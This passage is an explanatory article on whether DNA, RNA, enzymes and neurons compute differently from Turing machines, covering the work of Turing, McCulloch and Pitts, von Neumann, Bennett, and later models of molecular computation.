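# Biological computation and the Turing machine: whether DNA, RNA, proteins and neurons compute in a different way

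## What a Turing machine is, and what a difference in kind would be

Biological computation is the study of living things as systems that process information, roughly as computers do. A cell stores a long sequence in its DNA, copies parts of it, edits the copies and uses them to build proteins. A brain turns signals from the eyes into signals to the muscles. Biologists, mathematicians and philosophers have argued since the 1940s about how literally to take the comparison with computers. Some think a cell or a brain computes in exactly the sense that the English mathematician Alan Turing worked out in 1936. Others think it computes in its own way, and still others think "computation" is the wrong word for what molecules and neurons do.

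Much of the argument goes wrong because "a different kind of computation" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others. Telling them apart requires knowing a little biology and more about Turing's machine.

### The molecules and the cells

DNA is a long chain of four kinds of unit, which biologists write as the letters A, C, G and T. It normally comes as two strands wound round each other, with A facing T and C facing G. Either strand therefore determines the other, and a cell can copy the molecule by separating the strands and filling in the missing partners. RNA is chemically similar but has U in place of T and usually comes as a single strand. Cells make RNA by copying stretches of DNA, and then often cut pieces out and join what remains, or change single letters. An RNA strand can also fold so that one stretch of letters pairs with a matching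 stretch further along.

Proteins carry out most of the tasks in a cell. A ribosome, a large molecular machine, builds a protein by moving along an RNA strand three letters at a time. For each triplet it adds one of twenty amino acids to a chain, until it reaches a triplet that ends the chain. The chain then folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein can bind to. Enzymes are proteins (and a few RNAs) that speed up one particular reaction, such as cutting an RNA strand at a given sequence. Many proteins change shape when another molecule binds to them, so binding at one end of the protein can switch on activity at the other.

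Neurons are cells that specialise in signalling. Each keeps a voltage across its membrane, and signals from other neurons push that voltage up or down. When the voltage passes a threshold, the neuron sends a spike, an electrical pulse lasting about a thousandth of a second, along a fibre. At the far end, the spike usually releases chemicals that act on the next cell. Synapses, the junctions between neurons, grow stronger or weaker with use, and most neuroscientists think this is the main way brains store what they learn.

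### Turing's machine

In 1936 a computer was a clerk who worked out figures by rule with pencil and paper. *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (Turing, 1936) compared this clerk to a machine with a finite number of internal conditions, now called states. A tape of unlimited length runs through the machine, divided into squares that each hold one symbol or none. The machine scans one square at a time with a part now called the head. Its next step depends only on its present state and the symbol under the head. A finite table of rules lists, for each such pair, what to print or erase, whether to shift one square left or right, and which state to enter next.

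Turing's opening example prints 0 and 1 alternately for ever. With its four states numbered 1 to 4, the whole machine is this table:

| State | Symbol under the head | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | print 0, move right | 2 |
| 2 | none | move right | 3 |
| 3 | none | print 1, move right | 4 |
| 4 | none | move right | 1 |

Anyone can run the machine with a pencil. It starts in state 1 on a blank tape, prints 0, moves right and enters state 2. In state 2 it moves right and enters state 3. In state 3 it prints 1, moves right and enters state 4. In state 4 it moves right and returns to state 1, four squares from where it began. Those four squares now hold 0, a blank, 1 and a blank. Turing left every other square empty for rough notes.

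This machine needs no rough notes, because it never goes back to look at anything. His next example does need them. It prints 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0 and so on, with each run of 1s one longer than the last. It has only five states, and the runs soon become far too long for five states to record. So the machine goes back along the last run and puts an x beside each 1. It then prints a new 1 at the end of the tape, goes back to erase an x, prints another 1, and repeats this until no x is left. The new run then has one more 1 than the last. The table stays the same size however long the notes become.

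### The ladder of scope

The scope of a system, biological or not, is the set of problems it can solve, regardless of its speed or material. Scope comes in grades, and Akhlaghpour (2020), in *An RNA-Based Theory of Natural Universal Computation*, gives a convenient example problem for each. He also stresses that a system's grade does not depend on whether its parts are analog or digital, random or deterministic.

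The lowest level is the logic circuit, a set of gates such as AND and NOT with no loops and no memory. It has a fixed number of input wires, so only finitely many inputs are possible, and a look-up table listing the answer to each could do the same job. A circuit can be built to give the remainder of any three-digit number on division by 7, but four-digit numbers need another circuit. Engineers call the NAND gate "universal" because they can build every other logic circuit from it. Akhlaghpour points out that some researchers have wrongly taken this to mean that a chemical system with a NAND gate is equivalent to a Turing machine. Laboratories can make molecular gates fairly easily, but gates alone don't take a system above the lowest level.

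A finite automaton has a fixed number of states and reads its input one symbol at a time. Seven states are enough to find the remainder when a number of any length is divided by 7. Each state stands for one possible remainder, from 0 to 6, and the automaton starts in state 0. When it reads a digit d in state r, it moves to the state for the remainder of 10r + d divided by 7. For 365, the digit 3 leads to state 3. The digit 6 then gives 36, which leaves 1, and the digit 5 gives 15, which also leaves 1, so the remainder of 365 is 1.

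No finite automaton can correctly decide, for every string of opening and closing brackets, whether it balances, as (()()) does and )( does not. An automaton with 1,000 states must end in the same state for at least two of the 1,001 strings made of zero to 1,000 opening brackets. If those two strings have, say, 40 and 700 brackets, adding 40 closing brackets to each balances the first but not the second. The automaton still ends in the same state for both, so it gives the same answer for both and gets one wrong. An automaton with more states fails in the same way on longer strings.

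A Turing machine can check whether a string of brackets balances using three working states. It moves right until it meets a closing bracket, crosses it out, moves left to the nearest opening bracket, crosses that out too, and then moves right again. If it reaches the left end without finding an opening bracket, the string does not balance. Once no closing brackets remain, it moves back left to check that no opening bracket is left over. On (()) it pairs the inner brackets, then the outer ones, and stops with everything crossed out. The rule table is tiny, and the tape records how deep the nesting goes.

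So memory that can grow during the work is necessary for the higher levels but not sufficient for the top one. A machine with an unlimited pile of notes that can read only the top note can also check brackets, but it cannot solve some problems that a Turing machine can.

### One machine for everything, and a thesis about clerks

Turing then encoded each row of a machine's table as a few letters, so that the top row of the table above becomes DADDCRDAA, and replaced the letters with digits. The whole 0-and-1 machine becomes a single 47-digit number. Because a description is a string of symbols, it can be written on a tape. Turing constructed one fixed machine that reads the description of any other machine from its tape and prints what that machine would print. This is called universal computation. A system is universal if it can simulate every Turing machine, given a suitable description.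 A universal system doesn't need a tape and a head. Sliding tiles of matching colours and a few rules for deleting and rearranging terms in a string turned out to be universal too, and Akhlaghpour remarks that people often discover universality by accident once a system's memory can expand.

Even a universal machine cannot compute every function. Every Turing machine has a description number, so the machines can be listed in order, but there are too many functions from whole numbers to whole numbers to list. Most of these functions therefore have no machine that computes them. Turing also showed that no general process can tell from a machine's description number whether it will go on printing figures for ever. To solve more problems than Turing machines can, biology would have to solve problems like this one.

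The Church-Turing thesis, named for Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church, is the claim that a Turing machine can compute whatever anyone can compute by an effective method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) defines a method as effective if it has a finite number of exact instructions, gives the result in a finite number of steps when followed without error, can be carried out by a person with paper and pencil, and requires no insight or ingenuity. The case for the thesis is strong. Church's definition of computability, Turing's and every later one pick out the same functions. Turing also argued from the limits of a human clerk, who can tell apart only so many symbols, take in only so many squares at a glance and be in only so many states of mind. He did not consider this a mathematical proof. The logician Kurt Gödel, who admired the analysis,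 later objected that the mind "is not static, but constantly developing", so the number of its states need not stay finite.

A much bolder claim often goes by the same name: that a Turing machine can simulate every physical process. The argument about clerks doesn't support it. The philosopher John Searle was mistaken when he wrote in 1992 that, given Church's thesis, it follows trivially that a digital computer can simulate the brain. A brain is not a clerk obeying written instructions, so the physical claim needs evidence from physics. The physicists David Deutsch and Stephen Wolfram each put forward a version in 1985, and a careful modern wording is that a universal Turing machine can simulate any finite physical system to any specified degree of accuracy. (Perfect simulation can't be expected if physical quantities vary continuously.) Whether this is true is still an open question. In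 a partial result from 1980, Turing's student Robin Gandy proved that Turing machines can calculate the behaviour of any mechanism made of discrete parts, provided the parts have a minimum size and signals have a maximum speed. He excluded continuous systems, and the proof has some gaps even for discrete ones.

In *The Physical Church–Turing Thesis*, Piccinini (2011) defends a useful middle position under the label "modest". It concerns only physical processes that somebody could use to compute. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems*, this means a user can choose the input, read the output, repeat the run, and state the rule that connects input to output without referring to the device. The decay of a lump of radioactive material could be recorded as an endless sequence, with 1 for every second in which an atom decays and 0 for every second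 in which none does. If the decay is truly random, then with probability one no Turing machine prints that sequence, and the bold claim fails in its strictest forms. The modest claim survives because a user cannot choose an input for the lump. As far as anyone knows, every computing device that people have built satisfies the modest claim.

### No machine has an endless tape

Strictly speaking, no computer is a Turing machine. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) noted that most real digital computers have only a finite store, though we can imagine adding more as needed. He estimated that the machine then running at Manchester had about 2^165,000 possible states. Because that number is finite, the Manchester computer was a finite automaton, and so is every laptop. The objection that a brain cannot be a Turing machine because it is finite is therefore correct, but it applies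 equally to computers.

People call a device "Turing-equivalent" if an idealised version of it, with as much memory as it needs, would be universal. The idealisation is fair only if memory can grow while the rules stay the same. The bracket-checker passes this test because it can handle deeper nesting with more tape and the same table, whereas the seven-state automaton would need a new table to have more states. Akhlaghpour uses this test for biology, asking whether a system's description already fixes how much it can store. A string of RNA looks promising, since a cell can lengthen it without new enzymes. A network described by one equation per neuron looks much less promising, because its description fixes the number of variables.

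### Four ways to be different

The claim that biology computes differently may be about a difference of scope, meaning that organisms can solve more problems than Turing machines, or fewer. No experiment can settle this by itself, because any experiment produces a finite list of inputs and outputs, and a look-up table can reproduce any finite list. Settling it requires an idealised model, a proof about the model, and a reason to think that the idealisation suits the organism. Claims to exceed the Turing machine, whether based on analog networks or on living organisation, have to meet that standard.

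A difference of organisation is far easier to show. It requires only that cells or brains use different signals, forms of memory or levels of structure from a Turing machine, and they do. A Turing machine cannot perform the basic steps of an enzyme system, where a molecule selectively binds to its target, or of a network in which every cell updates at once. But it can calculate what such systems will do, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the thesis points out, so the difference in steps does not show a difference in scope. Some supposed differences of organisation are also superficial. Turing warned in 1950 against attaching much importance to the fact that computers and nervous systems are both electrical, since a computer can be built out of wheels and chemistry matters at least as much as electricity in the nerves. Being chemical does not by itself make a system compute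 differently. Being continuous doesn't either, because everything in a digital computer also moves continuously, and engineers ignore the positions in between for convenience.

The claim of a difference in efficiency is that biology solves some problems with much less time, matter, energy or program length. A machine can become more efficient without being able to solve any new problems. Given a thousand opening brackets followed by a thousand closing ones, the bracket-checker walks back and forth for about two million steps. Adding a second tape for a tally, with one mark added for each opening bracket and one removed for each closing bracket, reduces this to about two thousand steps but doesn't change what the machine can compute. The extended Church-Turing thesis is a conjecture about how far such savings can go. In Andrew Yao's 2003 version, if any device computes a function in time T,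 a Turing machine can compute it in T raised to some fixed power. This is a hypothesis about the physical world, and quantum computers may already be a counterexample. A biological saving could fall well within that limit and still matter to an animal that has half a second to decide.

The last claim is that cells and brains do not compute at all. Being able to simulate them on a computer is evidence neither for nor against this, since a computer can also model a river, and nobody concludes that the river computes. It is hard to say what distinguishes a computer from other physical systems. Suppose a rock warming in the morning sun passes through four successive temperatures. If we label them 0, 1, 0, 1, the rock has "printed" the first figures of Turing's first sequence. If such a mapping were enough, everything would compute, and the statement that brains compute would be trivial. On stricter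 accounts the rock does not compute, for instance because the same rock at the same temperature would cool in the evening, so its temperature does not determine what comes next, or because no part of it has the function of processing anything. One such account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on computation in physical systems calls mechanistic, treats both digital and analog processing as computation. On that account, showing that neurons do not handle discrete symbols would show a difference of organisation, and a further argument would be needed to show that they do not compute.

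This last claim also fits badly with the other three, although writers sometimes make them together. If a cell does not compute, it has no scope to compare with a Turing machine's. A proof that no Turing machine could simulate some organism would refute the bold physical claim, but it would not show that the organism solves any problem a computer cannot. The same would already be true of the radioactive lump.

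## Nerve nets, self-copying machines and enzymes on a tape, 1943 to 1982

Three early pieces of work made the comparison between living things and Turing's machine exact enough to test. In 1943 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts described nets of neurons as circuits of logic gates. In 1948 the mathematician John von Neumann explained how a machine could build a copy of itself from a coded description. From 1973 the physicist Charles Bennett compared the enzyme that copies DNA into RNA with a machine moving along a tape. None of this work showed that brains or cells can compute everything a Turing machine can, though people still cite it as if it had. It is more useful for understanding organisation and energy use.

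### Neurons as logic gates

McCulloch had been looking since the 1920s for the smallest possible mental event, one that either happens or doesn't and that implies something about its cause. In 1929 it struck him that a neuron's spike fit this description, but he lacked the mathematics to go further. Pitts supplied it. He had run away from home at about 15 and attended logic classes in Chicago without enrolling, as Piccinini (2004) recounts in *The First Computational Theory of Mind and Brain*.

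McCulloch and Pitts made five assumptions in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*. A neuron either fires or does not. It fires when a fixed number of its synapses receive pulses at about the same time, regardless of what it did before. The only delay that matters is the one at the synapse. A single active inhibitory synapse stops the neuron from firing at that moment. The wiring never changes. The assumption about delay matters most, because it lets time advance in equal steps, so that what fires at one step depends only on what fired at the step before. This allowed McCulloch and Pitts to use logic, whereas Pitts's colleagues in Chicago had been writing differential equations for the frequency of nerve impulses.

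Suppose every neuron fires if it receives at least two excitatory pulses and no inhibitory ones. A neuron with two excitatory synapses from neuron P and two from neuron Q fires if P or Q fired one step earlier. With one excitatory synapse from each, it fires only if both did. With two excitatory synapses from P and an inhibitory one from Q, it fires if P did and Q did not. With two excitatory synapses from P alone, it repeats P's firing one step later.

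McCulloch and Pitts used these parts to explain an illusion. A cold object that touches the skin for a moment can feel hot, whereas one held there longer feels cold. Call the skin's warmth receptor W and its cold receptor K, and let H and C be the neurons whose firing gives the sensations of heat and cold. Two go-betweens, A and B, complete the net:

- A fires if K fired one step earlier.
- C fires if A and K both fired one step earlier.
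- B fires if A fired one step earlier and K did not.
- H fires if W or B fired one step earlier.

The table lists which neurons fire at each step when the cold touch lasts one step and when it lasts three.

| Step | Touch of one step | Touch of three steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | K | K |
| 1 | A | K, A |
| 2 | B | K, A, C |
| 3 | H | A, C |
| 4 | none | B |
| 5 | none | H |

The brief touch produces heat and no cold, as it should. The longer touch produces cold, but then a flash of heat three steps after the receptor last fired. McCulloch and Pitts do not mention this flash, which follows from their formulas but doesn't fit their description of the longer touch as feeling only cold. The mismatch matters little, since they offered the net as one of several possible mechanisms. Anyone can work out exactly what such a net will do, and for nets without loops they also gave a method for finding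 a net that produces a given behaviour.

A net without loops can look back only a fixed number of steps (three, in the heat net), so it can compute only what a logic circuit with delays can. A net with loops can store information indefinitely. For example, a neuron that excites itself will fire for ever once triggered, which records that the trigger occurred. A ring of seven neurons passing a single pulse round counts steps in sevens. But a net of 20 neurons has only about a million possible firing patterns, and its next pattern depends only on the present one and the input. It is therefore a finite automaton, and like any finite automaton it must fail on long enough strings of brackets.

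McCulloch and Pitts wrote that a net with a tape, scanners and some means of moving could compute exactly the numbers a Turing machine can, and that a net with loops but no tape could compute only some of them. They called this "easily shown" and gave no proof. The logician Stephen Kleene found their treatment of loops obscure and thought he had a counterexample to part of it. In 1951 he took up the question of which patterns of input a net can recognise, and in *Representation of Events in Nerve Nets and Finite Automata* he proved that nets and finite automata can recognise the same ones. Rabin and Scott, in *Finite Automata and Their Decision Problems*, later listed nerve nets among the first definitions of a finite automaton. They thought that restricting memory to a finite amount gave a better model of a physical machine.

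So McCulloch and Pitts did not prove neural nets universal, and Piccinini traces the mistaken belief that they did partly to McCulloch, who told a colleague that their paper showed such nets "can compute any computable number". When a net has a tape, the net acts as the rule table and the tape as the memory. This fairly describes Turing's clerk, a brain with a pencil and unlimited paper, but it leaves open what a brain can do without the paper.

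McCulloch and Pitts also concluded that no organism can compute a number that a Turing machine cannot. This result is about their model, and it applies to organisms only if they are nets of the same kind. McCulloch and Pitts knew that real organisms were not, since synapses, for example, change with learning. They argued that a fixed net with extra loops could always reproduce the behaviour of a changing one, but added that "neither of us conceives the formal equivalence to be a factual explanation".

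The paper influenced engineers more than neurologists. Von Neumann borrowed its notation in 1945 for the first paper on the design of an electronic general-purpose digital computer, according to The Brains Blog's *Alan Turing and Neural Computation*. Computer circuits therefore resemble idealised neurons partly because their design drew on the neuron model, so the resemblance is not independent evidence about brains.

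### Von Neumann's doubts

Von Neumann became one of the more careful critics of the comparison. Yale invited him to lecture on it in the spring of 1956, but he fell ill and never gave the lectures. The unfinished manuscript appeared in May 1958, after his death (MacTutor, *Von Neumann Silliman lectures*). *The Computer and the Brain* (von Neumann, 1958) begins by calling the nervous system "prima facie digital", since a pulse is either there or not, and then explains why he added the qualification "prima facie".

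A typical neuron has synapses from many others, sometimes hundreds, and von Neumann thought it plausible that the positions of the active synapses matter as well as their number. Pulses can add up without arriving at exactly the same moment. Some fibres in the optic nerve respond to changes in brightness but not to its level. If particular combinations of synapses can set off a neuron, then the basic working part is the synapse, and the brain has 10 to 100 times as many parts as a count of neurons suggests. Signals in the body also switch between digital and analog form. Nerve pulses make a muscle contract, the contraction varies continuously, and receptors in the muscle turn it back into pulses. He saw the same alternation in heredity, where genes are digital but act by causing the cell to make enzymes, whose effects are analog.

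His main argument was about precision. A receptor encodes the strength of a stimulus in how often it fires, usually 50 to 200 times a second. Such signals are precise to two or three decimal places at best, whereas computers of the 1950s carried ten or twelve, which they needed because errors grow in a long calculation. If each step doubled the error it received, an error of 1 percent would exceed the answer itself after seven steps. He wrote that the brain does very complicated work at a precision too low for any known computer to operate reliably. He inferred that it must use few steps in sequence and do a great deal in parallel. His example was the retina, which reorganises the whole visual image in three successive synapses. The brain's way of encoding numbers is also more reliable, because losing one pulse from a train of a hundred hardly alters the rate, while losing one digit from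 a binary number can turn 64 into 0.

The inference depends on the assumption that firing rates carry the message. Von Neumann himself pointed out that relations between the pulse trains in different fibres might carry information too. But whichever statistics the brain uses, he thought its "language" must differ from the mathematics people write down. Our mathematics might then be a secondary language running on the brain's own, in the way that Turing's universal machine can follow the instructions of a different machine. He was describing a difference in how the nervous system is organised, and he called it a computing machine throughout.

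Von Neumann also made one of the first estimates of the space and power that computation requires. Taking the brain to have ten billion neurons and to use 10 watts, he got a billionth of a watt per neuron, against a tenth of a watt for a transistor. Neurons were smaller and used less power by a factor of 100 million or more. Transistors were 10,000 to 100,000 times faster, but the brain could still do roughly 10,000 times as much in the same volume or with the same power. Transistors have since become far smaller and use far less power, so that figure is out of date. His reasoning about design has lasted better. He argued that slow parts that are small and use little power favour doing many things at once, while fast parts that are larger and use more power favour doing them in turn.

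The most important gap for the question of scope was memory. If each of ten billion cells took in 14 bits a second for 60 years and the brain forgot nothing, it would need to hold about 2.8 × 10^20 bits, while the computers he knew held up to a million. McCulloch and Pitts had proposed loops of neurons as the memory, but he thought these would take far too many cells. ENIAC, an early computer that used vacuum tubes for both logic and memory, needed 22,000 of them and could store only a few dozen ten-digit numbers. He listed other candidates, such as changing thresholds, changing connections, self-perpetuating chemistry and genes, and admitted that "we are as ignorant of its nature and position as were the Greeks". Without knowing what the memory was, nobody could say whether the brain had anything like a tape.

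### A machine that builds a copy of itself

Ten years earlier, von Neumann had used Turing's machine to think about reproduction. In a lecture at the California Institute of Technology in September 1948, he raised a puzzle. If one machine builds another, it seems to need a full plan of the other, plus the equipment to carry it out. The offspring should then always be simpler than the parent, and a line of machines should degenerate, but living things don't. *Turing, von Neumann, and the computational architecture of biological machines* (Al-Hashimi, 2023) traces his solution to Turing's universal machine, which prints whatever the machine described on its tape would print. Von Neumann imagined a machine that builds whatever machine its tape describes.

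Von Neumann's self-copying automaton has four parts. The constructor reads a tape with the coded description of any machine and builds that machine from a stock of components. The copier duplicates any tape. The controller determines when the other two act. The fourth part is a tape that carries the description of the constructor, copier and controller together.

To reproduce the machine, the controller passes the tape to the constructor, which builds a new constructor, copier and controller. The new machine lacks only a tape. The controller then passes the same tape to the copier, puts the copy into the new machine and releases it. The offspring has everything the parent had, so it can reproduce too.

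The tape has to be used twice, once as instructions and once as a thing to copy. If the constructor had to build the offspring's tape as well, the tape would need to include a plan of itself, which would include a plan of that plan, and so on. The copier needs no such plan, because it duplicates each mark without regard to what it means. If the machine only copied the tape, however, it would produce tapes and no machine. Von Neumann objected to doing without a tape and having the machine inspect its own body and duplicate it part by part. A working machine is "varying and reactive", he argued, so inspecting it may change it, while a tape is static.

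Cells both interpret and copy DNA. They interpret it when the enzyme RNA polymerase copies a gene into RNA and a ribosome builds the protein that the RNA specifies. They copy it when the enzyme DNA polymerase runs along each strand and fills in the partner letters, whether the stretch is a vital gene or meaningless. Five years before the discovery of the double helix, von Neumann noted that his machine's description does roughly the work of a gene, and that random changes in it would behave like mutations, "lethally as a rule" but occasionally leaving a machine that could still reproduce. The same constructor can also read a longer description, so the offspring can be more complex than the parent, which solves the puzzle he started from.

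Cells do not match von Neumann's machine in every respect. A cell has no controller that stops one process to start the other, and thousands of ribosomes and polymerases work at once. A daughter cell inherits some of its mother's working ribosomes along with the DNA, so it is never a machine without a tape. The ribosome makes only a chain of amino acids, which folds by itself, so DNA can omit much of the detail that von Neumann's description would have to include.

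Von Neumann's constructor is universal in that it can build any machine that can be described to it. Reproduction doesn't require the scope of a Turing machine, so a cell's ability to divide is no evidence about its scope. A passage in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* calls the constructor's universality "absurdly overkill" if self-copying is the only goal. Von Neumann himself regarded bare self-copying as trivial, something crystals manage, according to Binghamton University's *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*. He was looking for the minimum that would allow machines to evolve without limit.

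Von Neumann later designed the key parts of a self-copying machine on a grid of square cells that all follow one rule and respond only to their neighbours. He left some of the constructor unfinished, and others completed it, as Pesavento (1995) recounts in *von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine*. Nobody ran the design until 1994. Agüera y Arcas reports in *Is Life a Form of Computation?* that its body has 6,329 cells, its tape is 145,315 cells long, and it takes 63 billion time steps to make one copy. He takes the parallel with biology as proof that DNA is "literally" a program. This is partly true of translation, because the triplet CGA is an instruction to the ribosome to add the amino acid arginine. But a triplet can only make the ribosome start, add an amino acid or stop, so in translation a gene is a list of steps carried out in order, like a player-piano roll. A computer program can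 also make the machine go back, or repeat a step until some condition holds.

### Enzymes on a tape

Bennett came to molecules through the physics of heat. Boltzmann's constant times the absolute temperature, written kT, is roughly the energy with which heat jostles a molecule. At body temperature it is about 4.3 × 10^-21 joules. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, who like Bennett worked at IBM, argued that erasing one bit must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, or about 3 × 10^-21 joules at that temperature. Before the erasure the bit could be 0 or 1, and afterwards it can have only one value. This lowers the entropy of the physical system by k ln 2, so the entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least as much.

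Ordinary Turing machines erase information all the time. When the bracket-checker is moving right and has just left a crossed-out square, it may have crossed out an opening bracket there or passed over an old cross, and it keeps no record of which. In 1973 Bennett showed that no machine has to work like this. A machine can record on a second tape which rule it used at every step. When it has the answer, it copies the answer onto a third tape and then runs backwards, using the record to undo each step and clearing the record as it goes. Only the input and the answer remain. Such a machine can compute whatever an ordinary Turing machine can, and because it never erases information, Landauer's minimum doesn't apply to its steps.

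RNA polymerase was his natural example of a copying process that can run both ways. At each position on the DNA, the enzyme takes a matching building block from the surrounding fluid, joins it to the growing RNA and releases a small molecule called pyrophosphate. Every step is reversible, so if there is enough pyrophosphate, the enzyme removes the last building block and backs up. Al-Hashimi calls the joining step of DNA polymerase irreversible, and in a living cell it very nearly is, because other enzymes destroy the pyrophosphate.

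The enzyme's direction depends on how much energy the reaction gives up per letter. If that amount is E, forward steps outnumber backward ones by a factor of e^(E/kT). At E = 0.1 kT the enzyme takes about 21 steps forward for every 19 back, so it gains about one letter for every 20 moves and gives off only 0.1 kT of heat per letter gained, well below kT ln 2. Lowering E further can make the heat as small as one likes, but the enzyme then advances more slowly. At E = 20 kT the ratio is about 500 million to one, and the enzyme almost never steps back.

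Bennett then imagined a complete Turing machine built in this style. The tape is a long molecule like RNA, with a different chemical unit for each symbol. An extra chemical group attached at one place marks the head's position and state. Each rule in the table has its own enzyme, which recognises a particular state next to a particular symbol and changes both as the rule requires. The machine is driven only by random collisions, which bring the enzymes to the molecule. Shapiro (2012), in *A mechanical Turing machine*, describes this "hypothetical enzymatic Turing machine" as a precursor of his own design. Nobody knew of enzymes that would do this, and Bennett didn't suggest that cells contain them.

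Bennett estimated that RNA polymerase in a living cell uses about 20 kT per letter, some 30 times kT ln 2. The comparison is imperfect because kT ln 2 is the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, and an enzyme that writes on a fresh strand erases nothing. (The erasing comes later, when other enzymes break the RNA down.) The extra energy makes the copying faster and keeps it moving in one direction. Even so, the enzyme works close to the energy scale of random thermal motion. By von Neumann's figures, a neuron uses a billionth of a watt and needs about 0.015 seconds to recover after firing, which comes to more than three billion kT per response. A neuron's response may combine hundreds of inputs, and its energy also goes to upkeep, but these differences are unlikely to explain a gap of eight powers of ten. If biology does have an energy advantage, it is more likely to lie in copying molecules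 than in spikes. Such an advantage would not extend the range of problems that can be solved, because Bennett's reversible machine solves exactly the same ones as Turing's.

### What polymerases and ribosomes do with the tape

Bennett's hypothetical enzymes would have rewritten their tape. To see what a real enzyme does, Al-Hashimi reduced DNA polymerase to a table of rules like Turing's. One letter of the old strand and one loose letter fit together in the enzyme's pocket, which has a lid. The enzyme responds to the shape of the pair, which is rectangular in outline only if the letters match correctly.

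| State | In the pocket | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | correct pair | close the lid | closed |
| Open | wrong pair | close the lid partway | ajar |
| Open | letter already joined | move one place along | open |
| Open | nothing | stop | halt |
| Closed | correct pair | form the active structure | active |
| Closed | letter already joined | open the lid | open |
| Active | correct pair | join the letter to the new strand | active |
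| Active | letter already joined | undo the active structure | closed |
| Ajar | wrong pair | open the lid | open |
| Ajar | correct pair | close the lid | closed |

Copying one letter takes six of these rules. The lid closes, the active structure forms, the enzyme joins the letter, the structure comes undone, the lid opens and the enzyme moves along. If the letter is wrong, the lid moves back and forth between open and ajar until the letter falls out. About once in 100,000 times, a hydrogen atom in a loose G shifts and gives it a shape like A's, and the enzyme joins it opposite a T by following the same rules.

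After copying a letter, the enzyme moves along and returns to its open state, keeping no trace of that letter. It therefore needs the same few states to copy ten letters as to copy a billion. It reads one strand and writes another, and it never uses what it has written to decide what to do many letters later. In automata theory it is a transducer, a device that turns one string into another with a finite number of states. RNA polymerase, which writes RNA from DNA, is also a transducer, as is the ribosome, which reads three letters at a time in one direction and writes amino acids. Shapiro and Al-Hashimi both put polymerases in this class. Such a device can compute roughly what a finite automaton can, which is far less than a Turing machine can.

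Al-Hashimi places proofreading a step higher. When DNA polymerase has joined a wrong letter, it can back up one or two places and remove it, which he compares to a machine with a pile of notes that can reach only the top one. This comparison overstates the enzyme's computing power. A pile of notes lets a machine compute more when it can work down through the pile to any depth and act on what it finds. Going back a letter or two to remove an error needs only a few more states.

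He concludes more broadly that biomolecules "are computing machines", because one can write such a table for any of them. But he also says that one can write a table for a turnstile, so having a table is little evidence that something computes. On the mechanistic account of computation, polymerase does compute, because its function is to handle strings of discrete symbols by a rule. By that standard, the last of the four claimed differences, that cells do not compute at all, is false for the copying of DNA, though the computation is very simple.

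Shapiro's 1998 design for a molecular Turing machine suggests what a cell would need to go further. He built it as a hand-operated plastic model, 29 centimetres at its longest. Each rule is a block that carries the new symbol with it, much as transfer RNA carries an amino acid, and eight blocks are enough to check that brackets match. The displaced blocks form a second chain, which serves as Bennett's record of the steps. A molecular version would have to recognise a state and a symbol together, move in both directions, and replace units in the middle of a chain by two cuts and two joins. Cells have enzymes that recognise, move, cut and join. Shapiro argued that the chemistry allows such a machine, but he thought engineers were decades away from making one.

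### Genes in pieces and marks on chromatin

A fixed chain of transducers, such as DNA to RNA to protein, is equivalent to a single transducer. But a transducer that repeatedly rewrites the same string can carry out any computation if the number of passes is unlimited. This is because a Turing machine's whole situation can be written as one string, the tape with the state inserted beside the scanned square. Each step changes only the symbols around that mark, so one pass of a transducer can carry it out. Looking for universal computation in a cell therefore means looking for a string that the cell rewrites repeatedly, with each round depending on what earlier rounds wrote. A later proposal about RNA editing starts from this idea, and two older candidates concern DNA.

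Ciliates are single-celled organisms with two kinds of nucleus, a working one and one reserved for reproduction. In the reproductive nucleus of *Oxytricha* and its relatives, many genes are split into pieces separated by other DNA, and the pieces are sometimes in the wrong order. One species has the gene for the protein actin in nine pieces, in the order 3, 4, 6, 5, 7, 9, 2, 1, 8, with piece 2 inverted. After mating, the cell makes a new working nucleus and puts the pieces in the right order. Each piece ends with the same short DNA sequence that starts the piece that follows it in the working gene, so the cell can line up the matching ends, cut out the DNA between them and join the pieces.

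In 1999 Laura Landweber and Lila Kari treated this gene sorting as a computation. In their model, a DNA string can recombine wherever a short run of letters occurs twice, provided the neighbouring letters are of the right kind. They proved that such a system, given enough copies of its starting string, can simulate any Turing machine. Biologists have observed the sorting itself, but the universality was proved only for the model, and it depends on a free choice of rules about neighbouring letters. A real ciliate has a fixed set of genes to put in order, and ordering nine pieces does not require unlimited memory. In 2008 Nowacki, Landweber and colleagues found that RNA copies from the old working nucleus guide the cell, and that injecting altered copies changed the resulting order. The cell therefore seems to be following a template more than searching for an answer.

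The other candidate is chromatin, which is DNA together with the proteins that package it. The DNA winds around a row of protein spools to form nucleosomes. Enzymes attach small chemical marks to the spools and to the DNA, and other proteins respond to the marks, for instance by switching a gene on or off. Many of these proteins work in complexes that recognise one combination of marks and then add or remove another. Bryant (2012), in *Chromatin Computation*, likened this to a rule table acting on a tape. Since the early 1960s, biologists had mostly described gene control in terms of logic gates, the lowest level of scope. A memory that the cell can rewrite seemed to offer a higher level.

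To prove that the model is universal, she gives every nucleosome three places for marks. The first marks the position of the Turing machine's head and is blank on every other nucleosome. The second holds the machine's state on the nucleosome where the head is. The third holds the symbol on the corresponding square of the tape. Each rule of the Turing machine becomes one complex that spans three neighbouring nucleosomes. If the bracket-checker has to cross out an opening bracket and move right, for example, the complex replaces the bracket mark on the middle nucleosome with a cross, erases the head and state marks there, and writes them on the nucleosome to the right. One complex carries out each step, and the process halts when no complex fits.

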